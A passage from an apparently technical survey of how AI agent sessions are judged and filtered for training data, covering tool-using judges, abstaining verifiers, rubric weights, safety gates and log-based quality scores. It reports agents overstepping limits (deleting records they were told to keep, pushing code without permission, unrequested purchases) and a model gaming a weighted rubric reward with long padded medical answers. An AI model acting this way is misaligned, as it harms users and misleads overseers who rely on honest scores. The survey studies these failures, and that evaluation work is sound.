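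In practice the errors are not independent. A misleading screenshot will probably cause the same error in most of the runs, and voting doesn't help. Voting also can't remove variation that arises before the repeated steps. With identical prompts, the Universal Verifier's agreement with human outcome labels varied between a Cohen's kappa of 0.64 and 0.71, which Rosset and colleagues attribute to randomness in writing the rubric. The three repeated steps all use the same rubric, so a developer would have to repeat the whole pipeline to average out that variation. A remedy that needs less computation is to draft several rubrics and have a model merge them before scoring starts, as Sun and colleagues do in VeriCUA.

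### Judges that investigate

A judge that only reads the session record can't find evidence outside it. One agent was asked for the release date of the latest version of a technical report and answered 9 August 2025. A judge without tools could not tell whether this was right, but a judge with a web browser opened the report's page, found the date 19 September 2025 and rejected the answer.

The example comes from *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for judges that can use tools. It has 155 tasks and 516 sessions in three areas: web search, files and databases, and office software. For the last two, the researchers replay the agent's actions to rebuild the final state, so the judge can open the files or query the database itself.

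Shi and colleagues tested two models as judges on the same sessions, both with and without tools, and several stronger models only without tools. They report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall (the share of good sessions that the judge accepts). For comparison, a judge that accepted everything would score 67 on a set with equal numbers of good and bad sessions.

| Judge | F1 without tools | F1 with tools |
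|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, low reasoning effort | 59.0 | 72.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.5 | 77.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75.1 | – |

Tools added about 13 points for both models. For GPT-5-mini, the gain ranged from 2 points on database tasks to 31 on presentation slides. Gemini 3 Pro without tools still did better than GPT-5-mini with them, so tools don't fully make up for a weaker model. All three models date from 2025, and newer ones may benefit less from tools.

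Letting the judge take more steps improved its verdicts in all four task types Shi and colleagues tested, particularly when the initial step limit was very low. Longer reasoning helped less consistently. GPT-5-mini did better at medium effort than at low or high effort, and DeepSeek-V3.2 did no better with extended reasoning than without it.

### Does investigation produce better training data?

A more accurate judge is useful for filtering only if the student learns more from the sessions it selects. *INTERLOCK* (Hao, He et al., 2026) tested this directly. Its system generates office tasks in which many files must be consistent with one another. Each task has a workspace, a request and a rubric that the agent never sees.

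In one task, an agent had to write a four-week recovery plan for a business. The plan looked complete, but it allocated 970 units of a supply item when only 770 were available, and it left a $6,800 delivery charge out of the profit calculation. Finding such errors requires arithmetic across several files, which a short script does more reliably than a model reading text.

Hao and colleagues compared two judges on the same pool of attempts by the model Qwen3.6-27B. Both judges used the same model, rubrics and rule for accepting a session. One read a text version of the workspace before and after the attempt, with a list of the changes. The other could open the files and write and run its own scripts. They then trained a separate copy of Qwen3.6-27B on each judge's selection, with the same settings and training budget, and tested both copies on three outside benchmarks.

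| Training sessions | AutomationBench | JobBench Main | JobBench Easy | Harvey LAB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.33 | 14.11 | 54.46 | 73.96 |
| Selected by the text-only judge | 13.17 | 15.14 | 56.53 | 75.28 |
| Selected by the investigating judge | 18.33 | 18.46 | 61.10 | 77.85 |

AutomationBench measures the percentage of tasks the agent completed, JobBench gives a weighted score out of 100, and Harvey LAB, a set of legal tasks, measures the percentage of criteria the agent met. The student trained on the investigating judge's selection did better on all four measures than the student trained on the text-only judge's selection. The first student completed 110 of the 600 AutomationBench tasks, the second completed 79, and the untrained model completed 86.

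This is unusually direct evidence because only the filter changed. But Hao and colleagues tested this on just one model, and a difference of seven tasks could be chance. Another model, GPT-5.5, graded JobBench and Harvey LAB, so those scores also depend on a judge.

To achieve this improvement, the investigating judge wrote an average of 12,280 tokens per session, 11.3% more than the text-only judge's 11,030. These counts exclude the file contents and script results that the investigating judge had to read, so total compute probably rose by more than 11.3%.

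### When the evidence does not settle the question

The judges described so far always return a verdict, even when they have found little evidence. VeriCUA, which Sun and colleagues designed for agents that operate phones and computers, can also abstain. It runs after the agent has finished.

The judge first inspects the device or the recording to learn how the application stores its data, then writes the rubric. The Universal Verifier requires the opposite order. To keep the agent's actions from shaping the rubric, the instructions require every mandatory criterion to follow from the user's request. The judge may use what it has seen on the device only to interpret the request and decide where to look. For example, if the user asked the agent to save a note, the judge may look in the application's usual folder, but it may not fail the agent for saving the note somewhere else.

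The judge then chooses its own checks, such as enlarging part of a screenshot, reading a file or querying a database. It can use only commands from a fixed list of read-only ones, so that it doesn't change the state it is supposed to assess. For each criterion, fixed rules turn the findings into one of three results:

- Met, if a direct observation supports it. The agent's message that it has finished is only a claim and never counts as support.
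- Unmet, if separate checks contradict it.
- Unknown, in every other case.

VeriCUA judges a session successful if all mandatory criteria are met, failed if any is unmet, and otherwise abstains. In the case of the three video clips, it read the phone's media storage and rejected the session.

Sun and colleagues tested VeriCUA on live phones and computers, using each benchmark's own checking program as the reference. Both judges in the table used the same model. The single-prompt judge saw only the instruction and the final screenshot. The table's figures are percentages.

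| Benchmark | Single-prompt judge: accuracy | VeriCUA: accuracy, abstentions counted as failures | VeriCUA: abstained | VeriCUA: accuracy when it decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld (phone) | 78.4 | 90.5 | 18 | 95.1 |
| OSWorld (desktop) | 73.4 | 79.5 | 22 | 88.7 |
| ScienceBoard (scientific software) | 71.6 | 86.4 | 30 | 91.6 |

The last column is not a fair comparison with the first, because VeriCUA skipped the sessions that were hardest for it to judge. It does show what a developer gains by training only on sessions with confident verdicts, but the developer also loses good sessions. On ScienceBoard, VeriCUA accepted 60% of the successful sessions, while a simpler system that writes one checking script per task accepted 72.5%. The simpler system also wrongly accepted 21.7% of the failures, compared with 5.4% for VeriCUA. When sessions are plentiful, a developer who wants clean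 training data would probably prefer VeriCUA.

The reference programs make mistakes too. VeriCUA accepted 28 OSWorld sessions that the official check rejected, but Sun and colleagues found that the check was wrong in about 18 of those cases.

A judge can abstain far less often when it has access to stored data. VeriCUA reached a verdict in 45% of AndroidWorld sessions when it could inspect only the phone's screen, and in 82% when it could also inspect files and databases. False positives did not increase.

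Abstentions also change how a developer should combine several runs of the judge. A majority vote that counts abstentions as failures rejects good sessions for lack of evidence. VeriCUA instead ignores the runs that abstained and keeps the verdict if the remaining runs agree. It abstains if they disagree or if every run abstained. This method wrongly rejected fewer sessions than a majority vote over the same runs.

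On a live phone, VeriCUA used about 39,000 tokens and 97 seconds per session, compared with 16,000 tokens and 60 seconds for the system that writes one script. On OSReward, a set of 1,019 human-labelled recorded sessions, VeriCUA used at least 345,000 tokens per session, about ten times as many as three simpler judges combined.

The added expense of an investigating judge is often hard to justify when it has only a recording to examine. On the full OSReward set, VeriCUA was 87.2% accurate, while the benchmark's own single-call judge reached 87.0% with the same model. VeriCUA did better on the 284 hardest recordings, scoring 70.4% against the single-call judge's 57.0%, but a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, reached 69.7% on those recordings with a single call. An investigating judge is most useful when the environment still exists and can supply evidence that the recording lacks.

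### A check first, then a judge

Model judges are expensive and can be fooled, so many pipelines run an objective check first and send the judge only the sessions that pass.

Using two stages also reduces false positives. If the check accepts 10% of bad sessions and the judge accepts 20% of those, 2% of the bad sessions enter the training set. But each stage also rejects some good sessions, and the second stage cannot recover the ones the first rejected.

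Mangannavar, Dugar and colleagues (2026), in *Training the Orchestrator*, use this arrangement for planning in PDDL. Their system turns a plain-language request into a formal description and a plan, and repairs both with a team of 21 specialized agents. The researchers wanted a small model to choose which agent to call next, so they collected sessions in which a larger model had made those choices. They filtered the sessions in three steps:

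1. A plan validator discarded every session that did not end in a valid plan. About 200 sessions remained.
2. The researchers expanded these to about 5,000 by rewording the requests and renaming objects, which does not affect whether the plan is valid.
3. A judge rated how coherent the reasoning was at each step and how good the final plan was. About 2,000 sessions scored high enough.

The validator has already established that the plan works, so the judge only removes sessions that reached a valid plan through confused steps. This affects the student indirectly, because the student learns only which agent to call and never imitates the written reasoning. Even with careful selection, the 2,000 sessions are all variations on about 200 originals.

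*HyperTool* (Du, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trains agents to write short programs that call several tools at once, instead of calling them one at a time. The first filter removes sessions with malformed programs, tool errors or failures that the agent never resolved. The remaining sessions can still have wrong answers, so a judge checks whether the tool results support the answer, whether the agent interpreted them correctly and whether the answer meets every condition in the task. The researchers query the judge several times about each session and keep it only if most of the verdicts are favorable. In all, 10,422 sessions passed both filters.

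It isn't clear whether this judge was independent of the model that produced the sessions. That model was GLM-5.1, and Du and colleagues name the filtering model as GLM-5.1 in one place and GPT-4o in another.

Du and colleagues also trained the model Qwen3-8B with each filter removed in turn. On MCP-Universe, a benchmark of tasks that need several tools, the model solved 9.93% of the tasks before training and 33.33% after training on fully filtered sessions. It solved 18.06% when trained without the execution filter and 21.05% when trained without the judge. The two filters therefore seem to catch different faults, since neither made up for the loss of the other.

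## How is quality divided into dimensions and combined into a score?

Many evaluators give one score for the outcome and another for the process, because a single number can't describe both what the user got and how well the agent worked. An agent can do everything right and still fail the task because a login page blocks it. An agent can also get the right result through poor work, as the DataTrace agents did when they guessed the right table without inspecting the evidence.

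Whether a filter uses outcome or process changes which sessions it keeps. A filter on outcome discards the login session, which could have taught a student to report an obstacle plainly, while a filter on process keeps it along with other sessions that left the user with nothing. When Rosset and colleagues ran the Universal Verifier on 597 GPT-5 sessions from a set of web tasks, 63.5% succeeded on process but only 39.9% on outcome.

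To score process separately from outcome, the judge has to decide which problems the agent could have avoided. Rosset and colleagues deduct process points for choosing the wrong product, inventing information or giving up after one failed attempt, but not for login pages, sold-out products or closed businesses. An agent that gets around an obstacle and delivers the right result succeeds on both scores.

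### The process score

As a formula, the Universal Verifier's process score is:

$$r_{\text{process}} = \frac{\sum_{i \in A} \text{points earned}_i}{\sum_{i \in A} \text{points available}_i}$$

Here $A$ is the set of criteria that apply to the session. Most criteria always apply, but a conditional criterion counts only if its condition holds.

In a hypothetical task, a user asks for the price and departure time of the cheapest direct train from Leeds to York on Friday morning, plus the seat reservation fee if the railway charges one. The agent finds the right train, gets the departure time slightly wrong and doesn't mention a fee.

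| Criterion | Points available | Points earned |
|---|---|---|
| Search for the right route and date | 3 | 3 |
| Report the price and departure time | 5 | 4 |
| Report the reservation fee, if there is one | 2 | 0 |

If the railway charges no fee, the third criterion drops out and the score is 7/8, or 0.88. If it charges a fee, the score is 7/10, or 0.70. Rosset and colleagues count 0.8 or more as a process success, so the same behavior passes when there is no fee and fails when there is one.

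The points act as weights, and the model that writes the rubric sets them. In one of Rosset and colleagues' examples, a user wanted to know the cost of a window seat on a direct AirAsia flight from Singapore to Langkawi. The rubric gave 2 points for running the search, 7 for establishing whether direct flights existed and only 4 for the cost of the seat. The agent earned 2, 7 and 1, for a score of 10/13, or 0.77. One more point would have made the session a process success, even though the agent had mostly failed to answer the question.

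Rosset and colleagues checked the final scores against human labels, but reported no test of how the rubrics distribute points. The human labels are also less reliable for process than for outcome. Two people who independently judged the same sessions had a Cohen's kappa of 0.57 on outcome and 0.45 on process.

### Faults in the rubric

Rosset and colleagues estimate that better rubrics produced about half of their judge's gains in agreement with people. The early rubrics' most obvious fault was including requirements that weren't in the task. One task was to find a live music event in Nashville on Eventbrite, then find songs by its artists on Spotify. The rubric also required ticket information, a link to the event and links to the songs, and the session failed with 5 points out of 9. Without those three criteria, the same session earned 5 out of 6 and passed. The instructions for writing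 rubrics now limit the criteria to what the task needs and forbid grading on information the user didn't request.

Some rubrics also penalized one error several times. In one task, an agent had to find the member of NSYNC or the Backstreet Boys with the longest last name and report his net worth. The correct answer was Kirkpatrick, but the agent chose Timberlake and looked up Timberlake's net worth. A rubric that compares every step with the correct answer deducts points for both steps. The Universal Verifier grades each criterion on whether the agent acted reasonably given what it believed at that point, so the agent loses points only for picking the wrong name, though the outcome is still a failure.

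*Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) takes nearly the opposite approach. It treats credit for a later criterion as suspect if the agent failed an earlier one on which it depends, and uses a graph of these dependencies to adjust the scores. The right approach depends on what the score is for. If an agent competently looks up the wrong singer's net worth, it deserves points for process, but the result is useless to the user.

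The Universal Verifier writes its rubric from the task alone to avoid the remaining fault, criteria fitted to the session being graded. The separate check for unrequested side effects covers problems that such a rubric can't anticipate. A side effect almost always makes the outcome a failure, but the agent loses only some of the process points, depending on how serious the side effect is. An agent that buys an unwanted warranty can still earn a fairly high process score if the rest of its work was good.

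### Averages and gates

The same problem arises whenever a developer adds up scores for several dimensions, because a good score on one can make up for a bad score on another. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) describes a sum or average, often weighted, as the default method. This is reasonable when the dimensions are speed and tidiness, but not when one of them is harm.

Suppose two agents have to free up space on a company's server. Agent A works quickly and writes a clear report, but deletes customer records it was told to keep. Agent B is slower and frees less space, but deletes nothing important.

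| | Weight | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task completion | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Efficiency | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Clear report | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Safety | 0.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Weighted average | | 0.80 | 0.74 |

A filter with a cut-off of 0.75 would keep the session that destroyed the records and discard the other. A gate prevents this by multiplying the rest of the score by the safety result. With the other three weights rescaled to 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, Agent A scores 0 × 1.0 = 0 and Agent B scores 1 × 0.675 = 0.675.

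Raising the weight on safety is a poor substitute. At a weight of 0.3, Agent A's average falls to 0.70 and Agent B's rises to 0.77, which puts the two in the right order. But nobody should use Agent A's session for training, and a developer with a lower cut-off would still keep it.

*Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for agents, uses a gate of this kind:

$$\text{score} = \text{safety} \times (0.8 \times \text{completion} + 0.2 \times \text{robustness})$$

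Robustness measures how well the agent recovers from errors that the benchmark deliberately introduces. Safety is 0 if a program, rather than a model judge, matches the agent's tool calls or the services' logs to a forbidden action, and 1 otherwise. Minor and severe violations both score 0, on the reasoning that an agent that takes even one forbidden, irreversible action is unfit for use. The benchmark records the type of each violation, so someone who disagrees can apply a graded penalty afterwards.

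### What an average does in training

The server example shows that an average can rank sessions wrongly. To test whether a model learns to exploit this, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained the small model Qwen3-4B on medical questions by reinforcement learning. A judge checked each answer against a list of criteria, and the reward was a weighted sum of the results.

After training, the model's score on criteria of the same general kind rose from 26.6 to 32.1. But its score on separate criteria, written by doctors about whether the answer got the important decision right, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Its answers also became four times as long. In response to a message saying that a baby had a fever, the trained model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and met neither of the doctors' two criteria.

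The researchers' explanation is that a reminder to drink water can add as much to the score as a correct decision about urgent care, and is much easier to produce. They then changed one thing at a time.

| Reward used in training | Score on the doctors' criteria |
|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum with different weights | 25.3 |
| Weighted sum with shorter answers | 27.1 |
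| Same criteria, in all-or-nothing groups | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall score from the judge | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups, each with a failure condition | 36.8 |
| Rewritten groups with partial credit | 36.3 |

Grouping the criteria helped, even with their wording unchanged, but changing the weights didn't. Partial credit worked about as well as all-or-nothing credit, so the benefit seems to come more from judging related criteria together than from requiring that all of them be met. None of the changes brought the score close to its original level.

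The experiment used single answers, not agent sessions, and reinforcement learning is probably better at finding easy points than a filter, which can only select from existing sessions. The effect also depends on the subject. On writing tasks, training with the weighted sum raised the corresponding score by 16 points.

A single overall score from the judge did well here, and *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) also describes this option. The judge receives the whole list of criteria, labeled by importance, and combines them itself. The developer doesn't have to tune numerical weights, but also can't see what weights the judge applied.

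Gates can also remove the differences in reward that reinforcement learning needs. When the researchers put all the medical criteria into a single group, every answer received the same reward in about two thirds of the sampled sets. A gate also makes the evaluator's mistakes more damaging, since one false alarm reduces a good session's score to zero. Gates are therefore safest where the check is reliable, as with a match against a log.

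*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses a milder version. It marks some criteria as essential, and an answer scores zero if it fails any of these or only partly meets two or more of them. Otherwise, the score is the weighted sum.

### Who sets the weights

Many schemes combine gates with averages. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ClawTrack*, score agents on 320 office and everyday tasks. Their outcome score has the same formula and weights as Claw-Eval's. For the process score, a judge grades every turn on four dimensions:

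$$\text{turn score} = g \times (0.4\,e + 0.4\,i + 0.2\,v)$$

Here $g$ is goal alignment (whether the agent is pursuing a relevant goal), $e$ is efficiency, $i$ is how well the agent uses the information it has, and $v$ is whether it checks its results. Each ranges from 0 to 1. An agent that works carefully in the wrong direction might get 0.3 for goal alignment and 0.9 for everything else, which gives a turn score of 0.27. The session's process score is the average of its turn scores. A session passes only if its outcome score is at least 0.75 and its process score is at least 0.60, so a high score on one can't make up for a low score on the other.

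Averaging over turns can hide one very bad turn, which is the problem that gates are meant to solve. In a session of 50 turns, 49 turns at 0.8 and one at zero average 0.78. The safety gate in the outcome score catches the bad turn if it broke a safety rule, but not if it was another kind of serious mistake. Wu and colleagues keep the individual turn scores, so a developer could also set a minimum score for the worst turn.

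The researchers chose the four dimensions from earlier work on agents that use tools, and set the weights by reasoning. For example, checking results gets a lower weight because early turns often have no results to check. They tried giving later turns more influence, but this didn't separate good sessions from bad ones any better. They don't report a similar test of the values 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2.

Human experts wrote rubrics for 40 tasks, and Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the rest using these as models. On a sample of 50 turns, the judge's scores had a correlation of 0.91 with the experts' average. This shows that the judge applies the rubrics much as people do, but not that the rubrics measure the right things or weight them correctly.

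The dimensions also overlap, with correlations between them ranging from 0.49 to 0.67. The checking of results was the most independent dimension. Under the judge's instructions, the four scores should rarely be the same, which may have made the dimensions look more distinct than they are.

Other researchers divide quality differently. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) multiplies a measure of whether the agent stayed within its permitted boundaries by a weighted sum of task completion (0.7) and two other measures (0.15 each). *RUBAS* (2026), which trains agents to be safer, has three dimensions for safety (the choice of tools, the arguments passed to them and the final response) and one for helpfulness. Each scheme reflects its project's purpose, so a session's score under one is a poor guide to its score under another.

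### Comparing sessions in pairs

A developer can avoid explicit weights and reduce ties by asking the judge which of two sessions is better. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) tested GPT-5 as a judge on 7,000 pairs of answers. When it scored each answer separately from 0 to 100, it used only about 20 different values, and 59.8% of the pairs tied, compared with 3.9% when it compared the answers directly. In the pairs where the separate scores tied but the reference ranked one answer higher, direct comparison picked that answer 78.5% of the time.

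A judge that has to pick the better of two answers may do so even when there is no real difference between them. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested two small older models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini. Their separate scores for the two answers differed on average by only 0.19 and 0.36 points out of 10, yet both models picked winners and often changed their pick when asked again.

Judges also tend to favor an answer because of its position in the prompt. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) deals with both problems. The judge may answer "no preference", and it compares each pair twice, once in each order. If the two verdicts conflict, the system picks a winner at random.

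*ArenaRL* (2026) compares whole agent sessions in pairs, judging each pair in both orders with a rubric that covers the reasoning and tool calls as well as the final answer. Comparing every pair among ten sessions would take 90 judge calls, two for each of the 45 pairs, so the system arranges the sessions in tournaments to reduce the number of calls.

Comparisons only rank sessions. The best of three failed attempts is still a failure, so a filter that uses comparisons also needs an absolute standard, such as a set of tests.

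### Four rubrics and a test suite

At ByteDance, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, combined rubrics with tests to train a coding agent. Instead of grading finished sessions, their judge chose among possible next steps while the session was still under way. It used four rubrics, each with a weight of 0.25:

- Workflow: does the step follow a recommended sequence, such as running the existing tests and reproducing the bug before editing the code?
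- Information gain: how useful is the information that the step will produce?
- Strategic value: does the step build on earlier findings and narrow down the problem?
- Error control: does the step avoid mistakes, repetition and irrelevant work?

In the turn-level version, the agent proposes three or five actions at every step. The judge gives each action 0 to 4 points on each rubric, and the agent carries out the one with the highest weighted total. The judge has to score the actions without their results, because running them all would require a separate copy of the environment for each.

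In the segment-level version, the agent produces three continuations of five or seven steps each, including their results. The judge compares them in pairs and keeps the one that wins most often. For the last segment, the choice depends on the test result instead. Longer segments differ more from one another, which makes them easier to compare, but bad steps within the winning segment stay in the session.

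As with any average, equal weights let high scores offset a low one. An action with scores of 4, 4, 4 and 0 averages 3.0 and beats one with 3, 3, 3 and 2, which averages 2.75, even though the first is likely to cause an error. Huang and colleagues then used the tests as a filter, keeping only sessions whose final code passed.

The agent was a 36-billion-parameter model. For each method, the researchers collected 500 passing sessions from the same pool of about 1,200 tasks, after removing tasks the model always solved. They trained a copy of the model on each set of sessions and tested it on SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks.

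| How the training sessions were selected | Tasks solved | Sessions with avoidable errors | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 28.0% | – | – |
| Tests only | 36.6% | 32.7% | 35.2 |
| Tests and turn-level choice, 3 candidates | 39.3% | 31.3% | 34.3 |
| Tests and turn-level choice, 5 candidates | 42.6% | 27.8% | 32.0 |
| Tests and segments of 7 steps, 3 candidates | 40.2% | 28.2% | 33.8 |
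| Tests and segments of 5 steps, 3 candidates | 40.5% | 27.4% | 33.8 |

All four rubric methods beat tests alone, and the best one solved 30 more tasks out of 500. The differences among the four are smaller, and some could be due to chance. The agents trained with rubrics also ran tests more often, in 87.8% of sessions for the best method and 81.7% for tests alone. The workflow rubric included an explicit instruction for the judge to favor running tests.

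The judge's prompt included the reference patch, which shows which files need changing, so the judge could steer the agent towards them. Some of the gain may therefore come from this hidden information rather than from the rubrics. A student that imitates such sessions might also learn to go straight to the right file without having found a reason to, although the error and test figures suggest that it learned useful habits as well. Choosing among five candidates at every step takes more computation than sampling one.

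Huang and colleagues also tested whether the judge has to be a better programmer than the agent. The judge was better in the main experiment, where it could solve 43% of SWE-bench Verified tasks itself. They then built an agent stronger than the judge by adding 500 sessions from Claude Opus 4 to the agent's earlier training, which brought its score to 48.0%. Training on sessions selected by tests alone lowered that score to 46.8%, while turn-level choice with three candidates raised it to 50.6%.

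Huang and colleagues conclude that a judge needs only basic skill at checking work. The result is weaker evidence for that than it seems, because a judge that can see the answer doesn't have to solve the problem. The gain over the untrained agent is also only 13 tasks, and they attribute the drop of six tasks to normal fluctuation.

People wrote the four rubrics, and the equal weights appear to be a default. The experiment supports using the rubrics, weights, and reference patch together, but Huang and colleagues don't report results with other weights, with one rubric removed, or without the reference patch, so we can't tell which of the four rubrics mattered.

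### Behaviors learned from real use

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) learned from data how an agent's behavior relates to success, rather than setting weights by hand (*A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*). They used 151,837 pieces of work by coding agents, each running from a user's request to the agent's statement that it had finished.

Critic Rubrics are a set of 24 features for describing a piece of an agent's work. The models o3 and Claude Opus 4 read a sample of sessions and proposed features that might distinguish successes from failures, and human experts merged, split and refined them. Thirteen features describe faults in the agent's behavior, such as too little testing or repeating a failed action. Nine describe the user's next message, such as a correction or a request to undo the work, and two describe technical faults in the environment. o3 then labelled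 each piece of work with these features.

Sessions from real use rarely come with a clear verdict on the result, so Wang and colleagues used two substitutes: whether the project merged the code change, and code survival, the share of the agent's lines that remained in the final merged version. They could calculate code survival for only about 4% of the data. The table shows the percentage-point difference in success rate when a feature was present.

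| Feature | Real use | SWE-bench | SWE-Gym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete implementation | +1 | −21 | −21 |
| Too little testing | −1 | −21 | −14 |
| Misunderstood the user's intention | −5 | −25 | −16 |
| User asked to undo the work | −13 | – | – |
| Risky action without permission | +5 | +19 | 0 |

On the two benchmarks, where success means passing tests, most faults in the agent's work strongly predicted failure. In real use the effects were much weaker, and the effects of incomplete work and too little testing were indistinguishable from zero. One possible reason is that people repair unfinished code before merging it. Dimensions that predict benchmark results well may therefore poorly predict whether people keep the agent's work.

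Wang and colleagues next trained a critic, a judge with 4 billion parameters, to predict the 24 features and the chance of success. The critic's final score is the predicted chance of success, so nobody has to assign points to the features. The features serve as extra training targets, which let the critic learn from the 96% of the data that has no code survival label. The critic takes about one second per piece of work, compared with 17 seconds for o3.

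The critic ranked eight attempts at each of 148 SWE-bench Verified tasks where the attempts included both successes and failures. Its top-ranked attempt was correct 73.8% of the time, compared with 57.9% for a random choice. A critic trained to predict code survival without the features reached 63.6%, so the features helped on this test. A critic trained only on benchmark sessions reached 45.6%, which is worse than chance.

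The critic was less useful for choosing training data. Wang and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter coding model on three sets of 3,673 pieces of real work. The model solved 46.6% of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks before training, 46.2% after training on a random set, 47.8% after training on the critic's selection, and 50.4% after training on work whose code people had kept in full. Compared with the random set, the critic's selection led to eight more solved tasks, and the work kept in full led to 21 more.

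In real use, risky actions have a small but statistically significant positive association with success. The +19 on SWE-bench is not significant and rests on only 16 cases. The real-use result doesn't show that the risks helped, since agents may take such actions more often in projects where people accept most of their work anyway. But a score fitted only to success could still treat pushing code without permission as a mildly good sign. A developer who doesn't want a student model to learn that has to forbid it with a gate.

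## Can quality be scored from the session log without a model judge?

Most of the process scores described so far come from a model that reads each session, which becomes expensive for several hundred thousand sessions. But the log also contains evidence of much of what such a model looks for, such as which files the agent opened, when it first edited one and what it did after an error. A program can extract this information without a model. *Quality, Not Just Outcome* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines seven such measures into a Trajectory Quality Score between 0 and 1.

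The score is meant for coding sessions that have already passed their tests. It is based on the assumption that a good agent searches broadly at first and then concentrates on the code that needs to change.

### The seven measures

For each step, the program records the type of action (such as reading or writing a file, or running a command), the thought the agent wrote before acting, the files the action touched, and whether the result looks like an error. Each measure runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

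One measure tracks whether the agent works on fewer files as it goes on. At each step, the program counts the distinct files the agent touched in the last five steps. For the second half of the session, it then computes Kendall's $\tau$, a correlation that is 1 if the count always rises, −1 if it always falls and near 0 if there is no trend. The score is

$$s_{\text{files}} = \frac{1-\tau}{2}$$

Another measure compares what the agent said it would do with what it did. The program uses a fixed list of words to classify each thought as reading, editing, running or searching, and skips any it can't classify.

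$$s_{\text{intent}} = \frac{\text{steps where the action matches the stated intention}}{\text{steps with a recognizable intention}}$$

The timing measure depends on the first real edit, which is the first time the agent writes to a file without getting an error. If that happens at step $t^*$ of $n$, then

$$u = \frac{t^*}{n}, \qquad d = \max(0,\; 0.2-u,\; u-0.5), \qquad s_{\text{timing}} = e^{-d^2/0.08}$$

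A session gets the full score if its first edit comes between 20% and 50% of the way through, and zero if it has no real edit. In the calendar example, the agent deleted the century rule at the second of six steps. Steps are counted from zero, so $u$ is 1/6 and the score is 0.99, even though the edit was wrong.

The remaining four measures are easier to describe in words:

- Focus of observations: the program computes the entropy of the characters in each tool result, which is low when a few characters make up most of the text. The score is higher the further this entropy falls below its level at the start of the session.
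- Variety of tools: the score is low if the agent keeps using the same tool.
- Change after errors: the score is high if the agent's next action after an error uses a different tool or different files.
- Guardrail: the score starts at 1 and loses points if the agent stops early, never makes a real edit, repeats the same commands or keeps getting errors.

Focus of observations has the largest weight, but it is only loosely related to quality. Li and colleagues acknowledge that an agent stuck in a useless loop can produce the same fall in entropy. Very short results also have low entropy, so a few brief confirmations in a row could raise the score.

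The final score is a weighted average. If a measure doesn't apply to a session, the program leaves it out and divides by the sum of the remaining weights. It excludes sessions with fewer than three steps or fewer than four applicable measures.

### Two passing sessions compared

Li and colleagues illustrate the score with two sessions on the same task involving Pygments, a code-highlighting library. Both sessions passed the tests, but one took 36 steps, while the other took 73 and included many interrupted commands and killed processes.

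| Measure | Weight | 36-step session | 73-step session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus of observations | 0.30 | 0.74 | 0.31 |
| Match between intent and action | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Narrowing of files | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.57 |
| Variety of tools | 0.10 | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| Change after errors | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Guardrail | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Timing of first edit | 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.53 |
| Weighted average | | 0.78 | 0.42 |

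The focus of observations contributes 0.13 to the gap and the change after errors contributes 0.10, which together make up almost two thirds of it. The timing scores imply that the first real edit came 53% of the way through the shorter session and 73% of the way through the longer one. That difference adds only 0.02 to the gap because timing has a small weight.

Under the rule for missing measures, an agent that makes errors and always changes its approach afterwards can, oddly, score slightly higher than one that makes none. If the agent in the shorter session had met no errors, the measure of change after errors would drop out and its score would fall from 0.78 to (0.78 − 0.10) / 0.90, or about 0.76.

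Li and colleagues set the weights by hand. Changing any one of three weights by 0.05 kept at least 93% of the same sessions in the top 1,024, so the selection doesn't depend much on the exact values of those weights.

### How the measures were chosen

Li and colleagues paired passing and failing sessions on the same task and kept a measure only if it gave the passing session the higher score in more than half of the pairs. The seven measures did so in 54% to 64% of pairs, and the combined score did so in 73%.

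Intuition was a poor guide to which measures would work. One candidate was the share of the agent's changes of direction that soon led to progress. The passing session scored higher on this measure in only 20% of pairs, even though a high share sounds like a good sign.

A measure's correlation with the number of steps also had to be weaker than 0.25, in either direction, so that it wouldn't just select short or long sessions indirectly. Length can be misleading. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) examined 9,374 sessions by 19 coding agents on the same 500 tasks and found that every agent's failed sessions were longer on average than its successful ones, by 14% to 112%. But when different agents were compared on the same task, the successful sessions were 10% longer. Agents take more steps on hard tasks and also fail them more often, which makes length look like a cause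 of failure.

Li and colleagues added the third requirement, diversity, after trying a measure that checked whether the agent explored first and acted later. The measure met the first two requirements, but when they included it, 99.9% of the top-ranked sessions followed that one pattern. A student model trained on them would have seen almost no other way of working, so they dropped the measure.

Mehtiyev and Assunção provide some independent support for measuring when the agent first edits. Agents that waited longer before their first edit tended to solve more tasks, with a correlation of 0.68 across the 19 agents, though stronger models may simply both wait longer and solve more. Agents that spent more of the session testing also tended to solve more tasks, but the Trajectory Quality Score does not measure testing.

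The score for how well actions match stated intent probably reflects wording more than real mismatches. It averaged 0.57 among the sessions available for training, which would mean that the agent did something other than what it said in 43% of the steps the program could classify. *Understanding Software Engineering Agents* (2025) labelled this relationship by hand and found that thought and action agreed 96.8% of the time for OpenHands, the agent framework that also produced Li and colleagues' sessions. A different underlying model could explain part of that gap, but hardly all of it. An agent that writes "I'll look at the leap-year rule" and then runs a search command has done what it said, but a word list could easily count that as a mismatch.

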